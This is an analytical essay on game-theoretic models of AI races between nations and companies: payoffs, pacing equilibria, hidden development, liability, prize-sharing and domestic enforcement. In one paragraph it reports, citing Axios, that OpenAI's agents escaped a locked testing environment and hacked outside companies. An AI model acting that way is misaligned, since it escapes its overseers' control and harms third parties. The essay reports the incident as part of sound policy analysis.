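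These thresholds produce four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. In preemption, both states race. Trust is a stag hunt with two equilibria, one in which both race and one in which both pause. In harmony, both pause. In subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races to catch up. The table applies their formulas to three sizes of lead.

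| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Harmony |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | None | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | None | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Shrinking the winner's advantage makes restraint easier. If W falls to 0.7, a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of nothing. For equal states, the threshold for trust then falls from 1.6 to 0.8 and the threshold for harmony from 8.9 to 5.9. A larger role for luck also helps, because racing then improves a state's odds of winning by less. Roussel and colleagues describe the role of luck as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula one side always wins.

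The 15 percent risk is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Median forecasts of extinction itself are often around 5 percent. Using 5 percent in the model would raise the threshold for trust to 2.9 but lower the threshold for harmony to 5.2. The harmony threshold falls because the risk figure also sets how much speed a racer gains by cutting safety.

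Roussel and colleagues also argue that leaders' estimates of C are probably rising. Their evidence is mostly open letters, polls, summits and new safety institutes from 2023 and 2024. It shows growing concern among researchers and the public, but it is weak evidence of what Trump or Xi would risk to win.

### Why greater danger might not help

Tan's model begins when AGI is nearly ready to deploy. The first state to deploy it is the leader, and the other is the follower. Let V be the value of AGI if it works safely, π the chance that it does, D the harm to each side if it doesn't, I the leader's cost of deploying and z the follower's share of the benefits. The payoffs are:

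- **Leader:** (1 − z)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- **Follower:** zπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's therefore removes it and leaves

(1 − 2z)πV − I.

A state prefers leading to following whenever this is positive, however large D is. Patience doesn't encourage restraint either, because there are no later rounds.

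Suppose AGI has an 80 percent chance of working safely, and the leader loses 10 points by deploying it whether or not it works. If it works, the leader gains V, which is 30 points, and the follower gains nothing. If it fails, each side loses D, which is 100 points. On average, the leader can expect to lose 6 points and the follower 20. Both would be better off if nobody deployed it, but each would rather lead than follow.

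| Harm to each side (D) | Leading beats following if V exceeds | The leader expects a gain if V exceeds | The two sides together gain if V exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region" because a state in that range deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. The region grows with D.

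The danger can even speed up the race if each side thinks its own AI would be safer. The advantage of leading then grows by D multiplied by the difference in safety, an increase Tan calls the saviour premium. If a state puts its own chance of success at 80 percent and its rival's at 70, a D of 100 adds 10 to the advantage of leading. Bessent's argument that an American lead is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models has this form. Chinese officials could believe the same about American models, and both countries would then speed up because each thought it was safer to lead.

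### Would the rival move anyway?

Tan compares leading with following, but never with a situation in which neither side deploys. If the rival would wait, a state that also waits gets 0 rather than the follower's payoff, and D no longer cancels. Let p be the chance that the rival would wait. When the winner takes all, holding back is the better choice if

p ≥ (πV − I)/[(1 − π)D].

With V = 30, a state needs to be 70 percent confident that its rival would wait if D = 100, but only 7 percent confident if D = 1,000. As in RAND's one-shot game, the required confidence depends on the gain from moving first divided by the expected loss from a disaster. If p is zero, no disaster is bad enough to bring restraint in either model.

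Abraham and colleagues are therefore asking a different question from Tan, as Tan partly recognizes. They ask whether two countries could settle on restraint, while Tan asks what a country should do if it assumes its rival will accelerate. Tan's contrast with nuclear weapons also depends on this assumption. A state that doesn't launch a nuclear strike survives because its rival doesn't strike either, so a worse war makes a first strike less attractive. A worse AGI catastrophe would likewise make accelerating less attractive if each state expected the other to wait.

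Although the United States and China are already competing hard, p may still be above zero. A government may build AI as fast as it can and still refuse to deploy a system that it considers likely to cause a disaster. Its rival might learn this by slowing down and watching how it responds, but Tan's model doesn't allow the rival to do that.

The cancellation also requires the chance of disaster to be the same whoever deploys. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, one state's pause lowers that chance from 15 to 12 percent even if the other races, so a bad enough catastrophe can justify pausing alone. Tan's result is more plausible when the rival's system is finished and nothing can delay it than earlier, when a second racer could lead the first to cut more corners.

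The same disagreement affects what we should expect from a "warning shot", a serious AI accident that leaves both countries intact. Tan predicts that it would raise estimates of D without slowing the race, and could speed the race up through the saviour premium. But p might rise too if both governments saw the accident and each saw that it had frightened the other.

More information could also help or hurt, depending on what it reveals. Katzke and Futerman want states to verify that their rivals are complying, which raises p. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, which can encourage them to take risks. Tan expects monitoring to calm the race while neither side is close to AGI, but thinks a laggard that saw its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system.

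### Liability and prize-sharing

The first of Tan's two proposals for changing the payoffs is private liability. Before deploying AGI, a developer would put money in escrow or issue a catastrophe bond, and would lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader would pay, so this cost wouldn't cancel out.

Tan calculates that the liability has to be 2D to make the leader delay deployment until the two sides together expect to gain, because a disaster harms both. The leader would pay this only if its AI turned out to be unsafe. Under the escrow rule, the leader would pay for any uncertified deployment, so the sum could be smaller. In the example with D = 100, the sum would be 40 rather than 200.

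Tan accepts that nobody could put up enough money to cover human extinction, but argues that a smaller sum would still discourage some unsafe deployments. For rival governments, the greater difficulty is that somebody has to hold the money and enforce the rule. A state that expected to dominate the world might also consider dominance worth the money.

The second remedy is to share the prize, for example through a windfall clause, an agreement by the winner to pass on part of its gains. To delay deployment by the same amount, the follower's share has to be

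z = (1 − π)D/[I + 2(1 − π)D].

This is 40 percent when D is 100 and 49 percent when D is 1,000. If the follower gets half, neither side has any reason to go first.

More of the models support prize-sharing than liability. Making defeat less damaging also encourages restraint in the models of Armstrong, Abraham and Roussel and their colleagues, whether through lower enmity, a smaller gap between A and B, or a smaller W. It can help even against a rival that is certain to race, because a state then loses less by letting the rival win.

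But a promise to share a decisive victory has the same weakness as any other promise by a rising power. Sharing along the way is easier to enforce, since either side can stop if the other does. The rivals could share access to models, chips or medical discoveries, though some of these would also help the weaker one catch up. Money alone might not reassure a government that mainly fears losing its independence.

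The table compares what the five models assume and how a worse disaster affects the race.

| Model | Winner's prize | Loser's fate | Cost of disaster | Effect of a worse disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Armstrong and colleagues | 1 | 1 − e, at worst as bad as a disaster | Everyone gets 0 | More precautions, because e falls |
| Katzke and Futerman | Military dominance, at great risk | At the winner's mercy | As bad for a state as defeat | Restraint requires less confidence in the rival |
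| Abraham and colleagues | A | B, which is above zero | Both pay c if either accelerates | The race becomes a stag hunt once c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B) |
| Roussel and colleagues | 1 | 1 − W | Both get −C, with a 15% chance if a racer wins | Trust becomes possible between equals, then harmony |
| Tan | (1 − z)V, minus the cost of deploying | zV, with z close to zero | Both lose D, whoever deploys | None if the rival is sure to deploy and equally safe |

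## How do rivals behave when they can slow down and respond?

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked if he would support a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The economists Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask why stopping together is so difficult. They model two firms that watch each other and react, whereas most of the disaster models in the previous section let each side choose only once.

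### When stopping is permanent

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever depends on whichever technology is more advanced. Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built. In an August revision, Fudenberg and Koh defend the assumption that stopping is permanent by arguing that rebuilding teams and infrastructure might cost too much.

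Suppose first that each firm sees at once when the other stops. Continuing a little longer raises all of a firm's later profits by some proportion, but puts them at risk at the rate λ. Once λ is as large as that proportional gain, a firm whose rival has stopped will stop too. If the firms are evenly matched, the point where they reach this condition is a ceiling on the race. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop immediately, which ends the danger. The firm prefers that to continuing, even if its rival would stay stopped while it continued.

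The ceiling can still be dangerously high. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 per unit of time and grows at a rate of 0.4. If a technological lead doesn't affect market share, both firms stop after 1.0 units of time, when the chance of disaster has reached 22 percent. If a lead wins market share, the ceiling can rise to 3.5 units, by which point the chance is 78 percent.

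The ceiling also depends on the danger ending when development ends. If existing systems stayed dangerous, stopping would only keep the hazard from growing. A firm would then stop only if its proportional gain from continuing was no larger than λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is how fast the hazard is rising and r is the discount rate. In the example, that fraction never reaches 0.4, while an evenly matched firm competing for market share gains 0.8 by continuing, so neither firm would ever stop.

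### When news of a stop travels slowly

Suppose a random delay passes before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind and the hazard continues. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β of 0.25, λ is 1 and r is 0.1. If these are yearly rates, the outcomes are worth the following multiples of a firm's current annual profit.

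| Outcome | Value to the firm |
| --- | --- |
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| Both race forever | 1.18 |
| The firm stops and its rival never notices | 0.74 |

Against a rival that will race until it sees a stop, stopping first pays only if news arrives at an average rate above

rα/(λ − α + β).

In this example, if news arrives at a rate above one fifteenth per year, an average delay of less than 15 years, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping. If news is slower, both firms stopping at once is still an equilibrium, but so is an endless race, in which disaster is eventually certain.

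Firms can tolerate a 15-year delay in this example because racing is so dangerous. Disaster strikes after one year on average, so a firm gives up little by stopping. If the hazard were just above 0.5, the longest tolerable delay would be about five years. Below 0.5, each firm would rather race regardless of what its rival did.

Even with fast detection, each firm would prefer that its rival stop first. With an average detection delay of one month, outlasting the rival is worth about half a year's profit, but while both keep racing, each firm loses value at a rate of 7.5 years' profit per year, so holding out for long would lose more than it could gain. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firms race past the ceiling by an amount roughly proportional to the detection delay.

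### Trust and the temptation to go second

So far each firm has been sure that its rival would stop if it had good reason to. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the rival might be a type that never stops, and they define trust as the probability, p, that it is not that type. The possibility of such a rival can make an endless race the only equilibrium, whereas in the 1982 reputation model, a small suspicion that the rival was a tit-for-tat player helped cooperation.

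The firms could end the race by stopping together at a time both expect, or one could stop first and hope the other follows. The table converts the thresholds into percentages for the same example.

| Average detection delay | Every equilibrium is an endless race if trust is below | Stopping first pays if trust is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1 year | 11.1% | 11.1% |
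| 6 months | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| None | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Between the two thresholds, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. The thresholds are low because racing is much worse than stopping together in this example. If racing were less dangerous, stopping together would require more trust.

Shortening the detection delay can make cooperation harder before it makes it easier. At 8.3 percent trust, the firms can stop together if the delay is four years, but they can only race if it is one or two years. If it is six months, a firm benefits from stopping first.

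The reason is that a firm can keep racing at the agreed time and wait for proof that its rival has stopped. If the rival did stop, the waiting firm gets 4.1 with a four-year delay or 5.5 with a two-year delay, instead of the 10 it would have had by stopping too. If the rival never stops, waiting protects the firm, since racing is then worth 1.18 and stopping 0.74. When the firm sees an 8.3 percent chance that its rival will stop, that protection is worth 0.40 on average. Waiting loses 0.49 on average with a four-year delay, so the firm does better to stop. With a two-year delay it loses only 0.38, so the firm waits. Its rival reasons the same way, and neither stops. Stopping first and relying on a quick response becomes the better choice only when news travels faster still.

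High trust doesn't guarantee success either, because two firms willing to stop may still race forever. When trust is above the threshold in the last column, the chance of this is at most (threshold odds / actual odds)², where trust of p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p). With a six-month delay, this upper bound is 90 percent at 8.3 percent trust but less than 1 percent at 50 percent trust.

Lawfare quotes Anthropic's conditions for an AI pause, under which laboratories in several countries would agree to stop and each would verify that "the others have actually stopped". If every laboratory waited for that proof before stopping, none would stop. They could stop first and check afterward, but that is much safer if a laboratory can restart when it finds that a rival has kept going.

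### When each side can change its speed

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let each firm choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any time, so a firm that pauses can restart. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1, and sets a threshold for how capable AI can be without risk. If the leading firm goes above this threshold, both firms face a common hazard, which may grow the further the leader is above it.

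A firm's profits again rise with its own capability at rate α and fall with its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both gain if they advance together. "Racing" means always advancing at full speed. "Pacing" means advancing at speed g, so that capability stays level with safety.

The effective hazard, λₑ, summarizes the danger of a race. It is the constant hazard that would give an endless race from the safety threshold the same value as it has under the actual risks. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, λₑ equals that hazard.

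Two firms that start level with safety and pace together see their profits grow at g(α − β) without risk. If they race, profits grow at α − β, but a disaster ends them at rate λₑ. Pacing is at least as good when

λₑ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The other cutoff concerns a leader whose rival always races. By slowing from full speed to g, the leader gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α and avoids the hazard. The rival's speed is the same either way, so β doesn't matter. The leader would rather slow down, at least briefly, when

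λₑ > (1 − g)α.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

The middle range exists because each firm's progress hurts the other. Without that harm, its width, (1 − g)β, would be zero. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with λₑ = 0.9 and r = 3, where each firm gets 0.40 if both pace and 0.34 if both race. Even so, a firm that expects its rival to race does best by racing too. As in the folk theorem, the payoffs don't determine which equilibrium the firms reach.

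The units of time are arbitrary. If firms discount the future by 10 percent a year, one unit is 30 years, and a hazard of 0.9 per unit is 3 percent a year.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because the firms give up less growth by waiting for it. At g = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Patience matters less than in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, the cutoffs don't depend on r. If the hazard keeps rising, patience makes pacing easier, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers later in the race.

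### Would a leader give up its lead?

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader holds back and lets it. Suppose the leader is level with safety and 0.1 units ahead, which is three years of full-speed development on the 30-year scale. With λₑ = 0.9, its choices are worth:

| Leader's choice | What happens after the rival catches up | Value to the leader |
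| --- | --- | --- |
| Race | It never catches up | 0.345 |
| Pace | Both pace | 0.370 |
| Pace | Both race | 0.340 |

The leader should therefore wait if it thinks its rival is at least 17 percent likely to pace after catching up. A leader that is further ahead would need more confidence to wait. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, a leader more than 0.29 units ahead (almost nine years) would race forever, even if it were certain its rival would pace later.

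An effective hazard high enough to support pacing doesn't guarantee it if the firms start too late. If they are level with each other but already well beyond what is safe, they would have to pause and live with the hazard until safety research catches up. In the same constant-hazard case, they would rather race forever if they are more than 0.06 units ahead of safety, or about two years of full-speed development.

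### Grim trigger and hidden development

The firms can also sustain pacing with grim trigger, where the punishment is an endless race. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, permanent pacing is possible exactly when it is worth at least as much as racing, which is the lower cutoff again. The threat is credible, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and no credible threat is harsher, because an endless race already gives each firm its lowest equilibrium payoff.

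This works so well because each firm immediately sees the other speed up, so a cheater gets no head start. Unlike grim trigger, the earlier pacing strategy can forgive a mistake, because it depends only on where the firms and safety now stand. A firm that sprinted ahead by accident could wait for its rival and return to pacing, if it hadn't gone too far.

In practice, companies develop models privately before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals see only deployed models, and only deployed models earn profits or create danger. A firm that secretly sprints can then build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead in the race that follows. With a constant hazard, cheating is worth

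(1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b,

where a = r − α + gβ + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. The part before the plus sign is what the cheater earns before its rival's response reaches the market, and the rest is what it earns afterward. Pacing survives if this total is no larger than the value of pacing, 1/(r − g(α − β)), which is 0.40 here. The table gives the longest lag that meets this condition.

| Hazard | Longest lag that permits pacing | The same lag if one unit is 30 years |
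| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 2.6 years |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 5.9 years |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 10.5 years |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 18 years |
| 1 or more | Any | Any |

These lags look long partly because the 30-year scale implies that a firm's own development raises its profits by only about 7 percent a year. If everything in the model, including discounting, happened ten times as fast, the 2.6 years would shrink to about three months.

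The assumption that hidden models are harmless is doubtful. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies. If undeployed models are dangerous too, a firm that cheats by secretly racing ahead faces risk sooner, which makes cheating somewhat less attractive. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal progress.

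### From firms to states

In both papers, Fudenberg and Koh write about firms that maximize profits and suggest in a footnote that the results may apply to the United States and China. The assumption that rivals can adjust their speed fits states better than the assumption that stopping is permanent, because a government that halts a program can usually restart it. A government would also lose more than profits in a disaster, which favors pacing.

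The safety threshold is harder to apply to real AI systems. Both firms in the model know exactly where it is and how fast it is moving, but no such line exists for real systems. Washington and Beijing could each try to pace and still disagree about whether the other had gone too far. They could also disagree about the hazard, and in the worked example pacing fails if one side puts it at 0.4, even if the other puts it at 0.9.

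Governments may also care more than firms do about being ahead, which would bring β closer to α. With α = 2, β = 1.9 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.05 and 1. Pacing becomes possible at almost any hazard, because the two sides gain almost nothing by racing together. But racing remains an equilibrium up to the same hazard as before, so intense rivalry widens the range of hazards where the outcome depends on what each government expects the other to do.

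### What a final prize would change

Nobody wins outright in either paper's model. A firm that falls behind earns less but can still race, and only a disaster ends the game. In Gan's response-window model, by contrast, a secret advance can succeed before the rival has time to respond.

Even a prize that isn't final can speed up a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. In the main case, a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. Gan then varies how much arriving early matters while the laboratories go from automating AI programming to surpassing the best human experts.

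| How much arriving early improves the odds | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 55 months | 12% |
| Half as much as in the main case | 29 months | 49% |
| Main case | 18 months | 75% |
| Twice as much | 15 months | 81% |

Gan fitted the contest to the 18 months and the 75 percent, which came from a scenario, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the numbers. In the contest, the laboratories also commit a fixed share of computing power to research, so none can punish another for speeding up.

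Adding a final prize to Fudenberg and Koh's example gives a rough idea of how such a prize would affect pacing. With a hazard of 0.9 and a lag of 0.2 (well within the limit of 0.61), pacing is worth 0.40 and a secret sprint 0.37, so neither side cheats. If the sprint might also bring a decisive victory worth 2, five times as much as pacing, the breakout condition implies that cheating is the better choice once the chance of victory exceeds (0.40 − 0.37)/(2 − 0.37), or about 1.7 percent.

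The threat of an open race would weaken too. Suppose each side had a small chance of winning that prize in the race and an equal chance of losing everything. Once that chance passed about 4 percent, racing would be worth more than pacing, so the race that grim trigger imposes as punishment would no longer deter cheating.

Slowing down alone would also become more dangerous. Above the upper cutoff, a leader slows down even if its rival keeps racing, because it loses only some profit growth. If letting the rival catch up could mean permanent defeat, the leader might keep racing at a hazard level where it would otherwise slow down.

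## What changes when each state contains competing AI firms?

Most of the models so far treat each rival as a single decision-maker. In the United States and China, though, companies build the most advanced AI, and they compete with others in their own country. A government can therefore keep a promise to hold back only to the extent that it controls those companies.

*Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes diplomacy as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with a foreign government and with the people at home whose consent they need, such as legislators and companies. Putnam calls the set of deals acceptable at home a country's win-set, and two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. He also distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break its promise, from involuntary defection, in which it can't get the consent it needs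 at home to keep it. For example, American negotiators agreed in the 1960s to give up a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to approve the change.

Tsebelis (1990) argued in *Nested Games* that a choice may look foolish in one game but make sense given the other games the player is in. A laboratory that thinks racing is dangerous may race anyway because it would lose customers and investors if it slowed down. A president who would benefit from restraint abroad may reject it because it looks weak to voters.

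### An honest government with a disobedient firm

Suppose Washington and Beijing tacitly limit the size of training runs, and Washington wants to keep to the limit. The United States has three laboratories, which would gain $20 billion, $12 billion and $9 billion respectively by secretly exceeding the limit while the others complied. The government has a 50 percent chance of catching a violator and fines it $30 billion. The expected fine is $15 billion, so only the first laboratory can expect to gain by cheating.

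The others may not comply for long. If every cheater takes $6 billion of business from each laboratory that complies, the second laboratory has $18 billion at stake and cheats too. That raises the third's stake to $21 billion, so it also cheats. An expected fine of just over $20 billion would have deterred all three, because nobody would have cheated first. Washington could do this with a fine of more than $40 billion, or by raising its chance of catching a violator above two-thirds.

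When an American laboratory breaks the limit, Beijing can't tell whether the laboratory disobeyed or Washington secretly approved. Putnam noted that a government that cheats on purpose has reason to pretend it had no choice. Suppose that before the breach Beijing was 80 percent confident that Washington was honest, and believed a dishonest Washington would produce a breach 90 percent of the time. The better an honest Washington could control its laboratories, the more a breach should lower Beijing's confidence.

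| Chance of a breach if Washington is honest | Beijing's confidence in Washington after a breach |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 18% |
| 20% | 47% |
| 50% | 69% |

A government with weak control over its AI firms can plausibly blame them for a breach, whether or not it was trying to comply. If Beijing retaliates after every American breach, it will often punish a government that was trying to comply. But if Beijing accepts the excuse, Washington can cheat through its companies.

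Washington can help restore Beijing's confidence by publicly punishing the laboratory. Suppose an honest government would do so 90 percent of the time and a dishonest one only 20 percent. In the middle row of the table, a public punishment would raise that confidence from 47 to 80 percent, while a failure to punish would cut it to 10 percent. So Beijing may learn more from how Washington responds to a breach than from the breach itself.

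### Why reciprocity weakens in larger groups

With two players, retaliation hurts only the cheater. If five laboratories are going slow and one cheats, the other four can retaliate by speeding up, but then they harm one another as well as the cheater.

Boyd and Richerson (1988), in *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups*, modeled players who cooperate as long as enough of the others did so in the previous round. A single defector ends the cooperation if these players require everyone to cooperate, but tolerating a few defectors lets some players take advantage of the rest. Boyd and Richerson found that the conditions under which reciprocity can spread become very restrictive as groups grow. For example, if nine players in ten are strict reciprocators and the rest always defect, a reciprocator has a 90 percent chance of lasting cooperation with one randomly chosen partner, 66 percent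 with four, and 39 percent with nine.

Accidents also become more frequent. The next table assumes that both governments are honest and use grim trigger, with the standard payoffs and a δ of 0.9. Each laboratory has a 2 percent chance per round of breaking the limit against orders, and any breach starts a permanent race. The values exclude harm from the breach itself.

| Laboratories in the two countries together | Average rounds until the first breach | Value of restraint to each government |
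| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25 | 24.7 |
| 4 | 13 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 7 | 18.5 |
| 16 | 4 | 15.7 |

Restraint would be worth 30 points without breaches, compared with 10 for a permanent race. With 30 laboratories, the value of restraint falls just below the 14 points a government would get by cheating immediately, so even two honest governments could no longer rely on grim trigger.

The number of players matters less when everyone can see exactly who did what. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) points out that the δ grim trigger requires under perfect monitoring doesn't depend on the number of players. *Institutional Structure and the Logic of Ongoing Collective Action* (Bendor and Mookherjee, 1987) likewise found that reciprocity can sustain cooperation in a group when monitoring is perfect but quickly loses its value when monitoring is imperfect.

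In one result from Wolitzky's survey, patience (δ) and information can substitute for each other. Let N be the number of players and K the number of bits of information that monitoring produces each round, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. If signals are noisy and (1 − δ)N/K is too large, players have little reason to do anything except what benefits them immediately. With ten players, a δ of 0.9 and a separate yes-or-no report on each player, the ratio is 0.1. If a single yes-or-no report covered all ten, δ would have to be 0.99 to give the same ratio.

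Collective punishment is much less effective. Wolitzky shows that when a noisy group relies on it, the patience required for cooperation rises almost exponentially with the number of players. Punishing harshly after every bad signal would end cooperation by accident, but if the group punished only after very bad signals, each player would have little reason to think its own conduct mattered. These results concern large populations, so for a few dozen AI companies they show the direction of the effect but not an exact limit.

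### Targeted sanctions and smaller groups

If a government can identify the offending company, it can punish that company alone, for instance by cutting off its chips or its government contracts. The other companies then have no reason to speed up in response. Wolitzky describes the opposite approach, called contagion, in which players who meet a defector defect against everyone they meet afterward. This threat can deter cheating even among strangers, but he argues that if a few players might be irrational, cooperation requires penalties aimed at individuals. Those penalties need far more information and communication than contagion does.

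Bendor and Mookherjee proposed dividing a large group into smaller units. Members of each unit rely on reciprocity, while a central authority rewards or punishes individuals. They found that this arrangement was more stable than reciprocity alone and often produced more cooperation than central control alone.

*Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (Fearon and Laitin, 1996) analyzes a related arrangement in which members of one ethnic group ignore an offense by someone from another group and trust that group to punish its own member. In the AI equivalent, Beijing would overlook a breach by an American laboratory as long as Washington punished it, and Washington would do the same for Chinese laboratories. This keeps the international game between two players, however many companies each country has. The arrangement fails if either government can't find its own violators or doesn't want to punish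 them.

Some evidence suggests that groups find it easier to discipline their own members. In a study of rural Kenya that Wolitzky discusses, school committees in more ethnically diverse areas were less likely to press parents who were behind on their fees. The researchers attributed this to parents being able to put social pressure on others in their own ethnic group but not on outsiders.

### AI races in the laboratory

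In the AI-race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, participants played the role of companies. The researchers recruited them online, and 340 completed the experiment. In each round, two players earned 1 point each if both chose safe development and 2 each if both chose unsafe development. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The final prize was much larger, at 100 points, which were worth £2. The rates below are from the second round onward.

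| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe choices |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference to how recklessly people played. Players were somewhat more reckless when the maximum was 10 percent, but the researchers added that treatment after seeing the first results, and the difference was barely statistically significant. Players' choices in a separate set of gambles, meant to measure their appetite for risk, did not predict unsafe play.

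The rival's behavior predicted a player's choices better. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one. This is a correlation, since both choices also reflect what happened earlier in the race, but it resembles the reciprocity people show in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

Fernández Domingos and Han also compared four simple strategies. Always choosing safe development was never an equilibrium. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, the only equilibrium was to begin safely and then copy the rival, as in tit-for-tat. This is partly due to a rule peculiar to this game. Only winners and tied players can suffer a setback, so a copier who stays half a step behind an unsafe rival avoids one. The risk was also private, so one player's recklessness could not harm the other in the way an AI catastrophe would.

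In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* tested language models on the same game. In two-player races, the share of unsafe choices over the first five rounds ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. Claude Sonnet 5 chose unsafe development 22 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 percent. The researchers then ran 180 races with three to five companies, using two small OpenAI models.

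| Companies in the race | Unsafe choices, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices, GPT-5.4-nano |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three | 16% | 84% |
| Four | 27% | 87% |
| Five | 22% | 84% |

Unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of companies for either model. The researchers don't treat these differences as an effect of group size, because adding a company also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt. If every company chose safe development, each earned 1 point a round with two companies but lost 0.2 points with five. The study also had no two-company races that matched the larger ones.

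The models' choices may reveal little about strategy. Describing a company's executive as risk-seeking instead of cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. When the researchers tested another model's understanding of the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. The experiment by Boczoń and colleagues is better evidence about how the number of players affects cooperation. In that experiment, people cooperated far less in groups of four than in pairs.

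### The companies' calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. It did not call for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). The signatories argued that no company or country could slow the pace alone.

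On September 12, Amodei published an essay arguing that developers needed to slow the pace of progress, and within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). They had not settled what "slow" meant or what oversight they would accept.

Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, since none wants to slow down without assurance that the others won't take advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and AI stocks fell after the announcements. But Altman said OpenAI would delay its share sale because of its safety work, which is better evidence of sincerity than a statement of agreement.

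The leaders may also have been trying to influence Washington. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid harsher regulation, with congressional elections less than two months away. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their calls were an attempt to shape regulation in their own favor. But if the companies do face a prisoner's dilemma, a refusal to slow down unilaterally doesn't prove that they were insincere about a joint slowdown.

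Amodei also connected the two levels of competition, writing that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. That lead was two to nine months, according to estimates available in 2026. American companies could therefore use it up in less than a year by slowing down, unless Beijing also slowed its own companies.

### Antitrust law

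American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. It generally permits companies to act alike without an agreement, so each AI company could lawfully slow down on its own in the hope that the others would follow. But to make such restraint reliable, the companies would probably need to talk, set a common limit and check one another's compliance, and each of these steps would make their restraint look more like an agreement.

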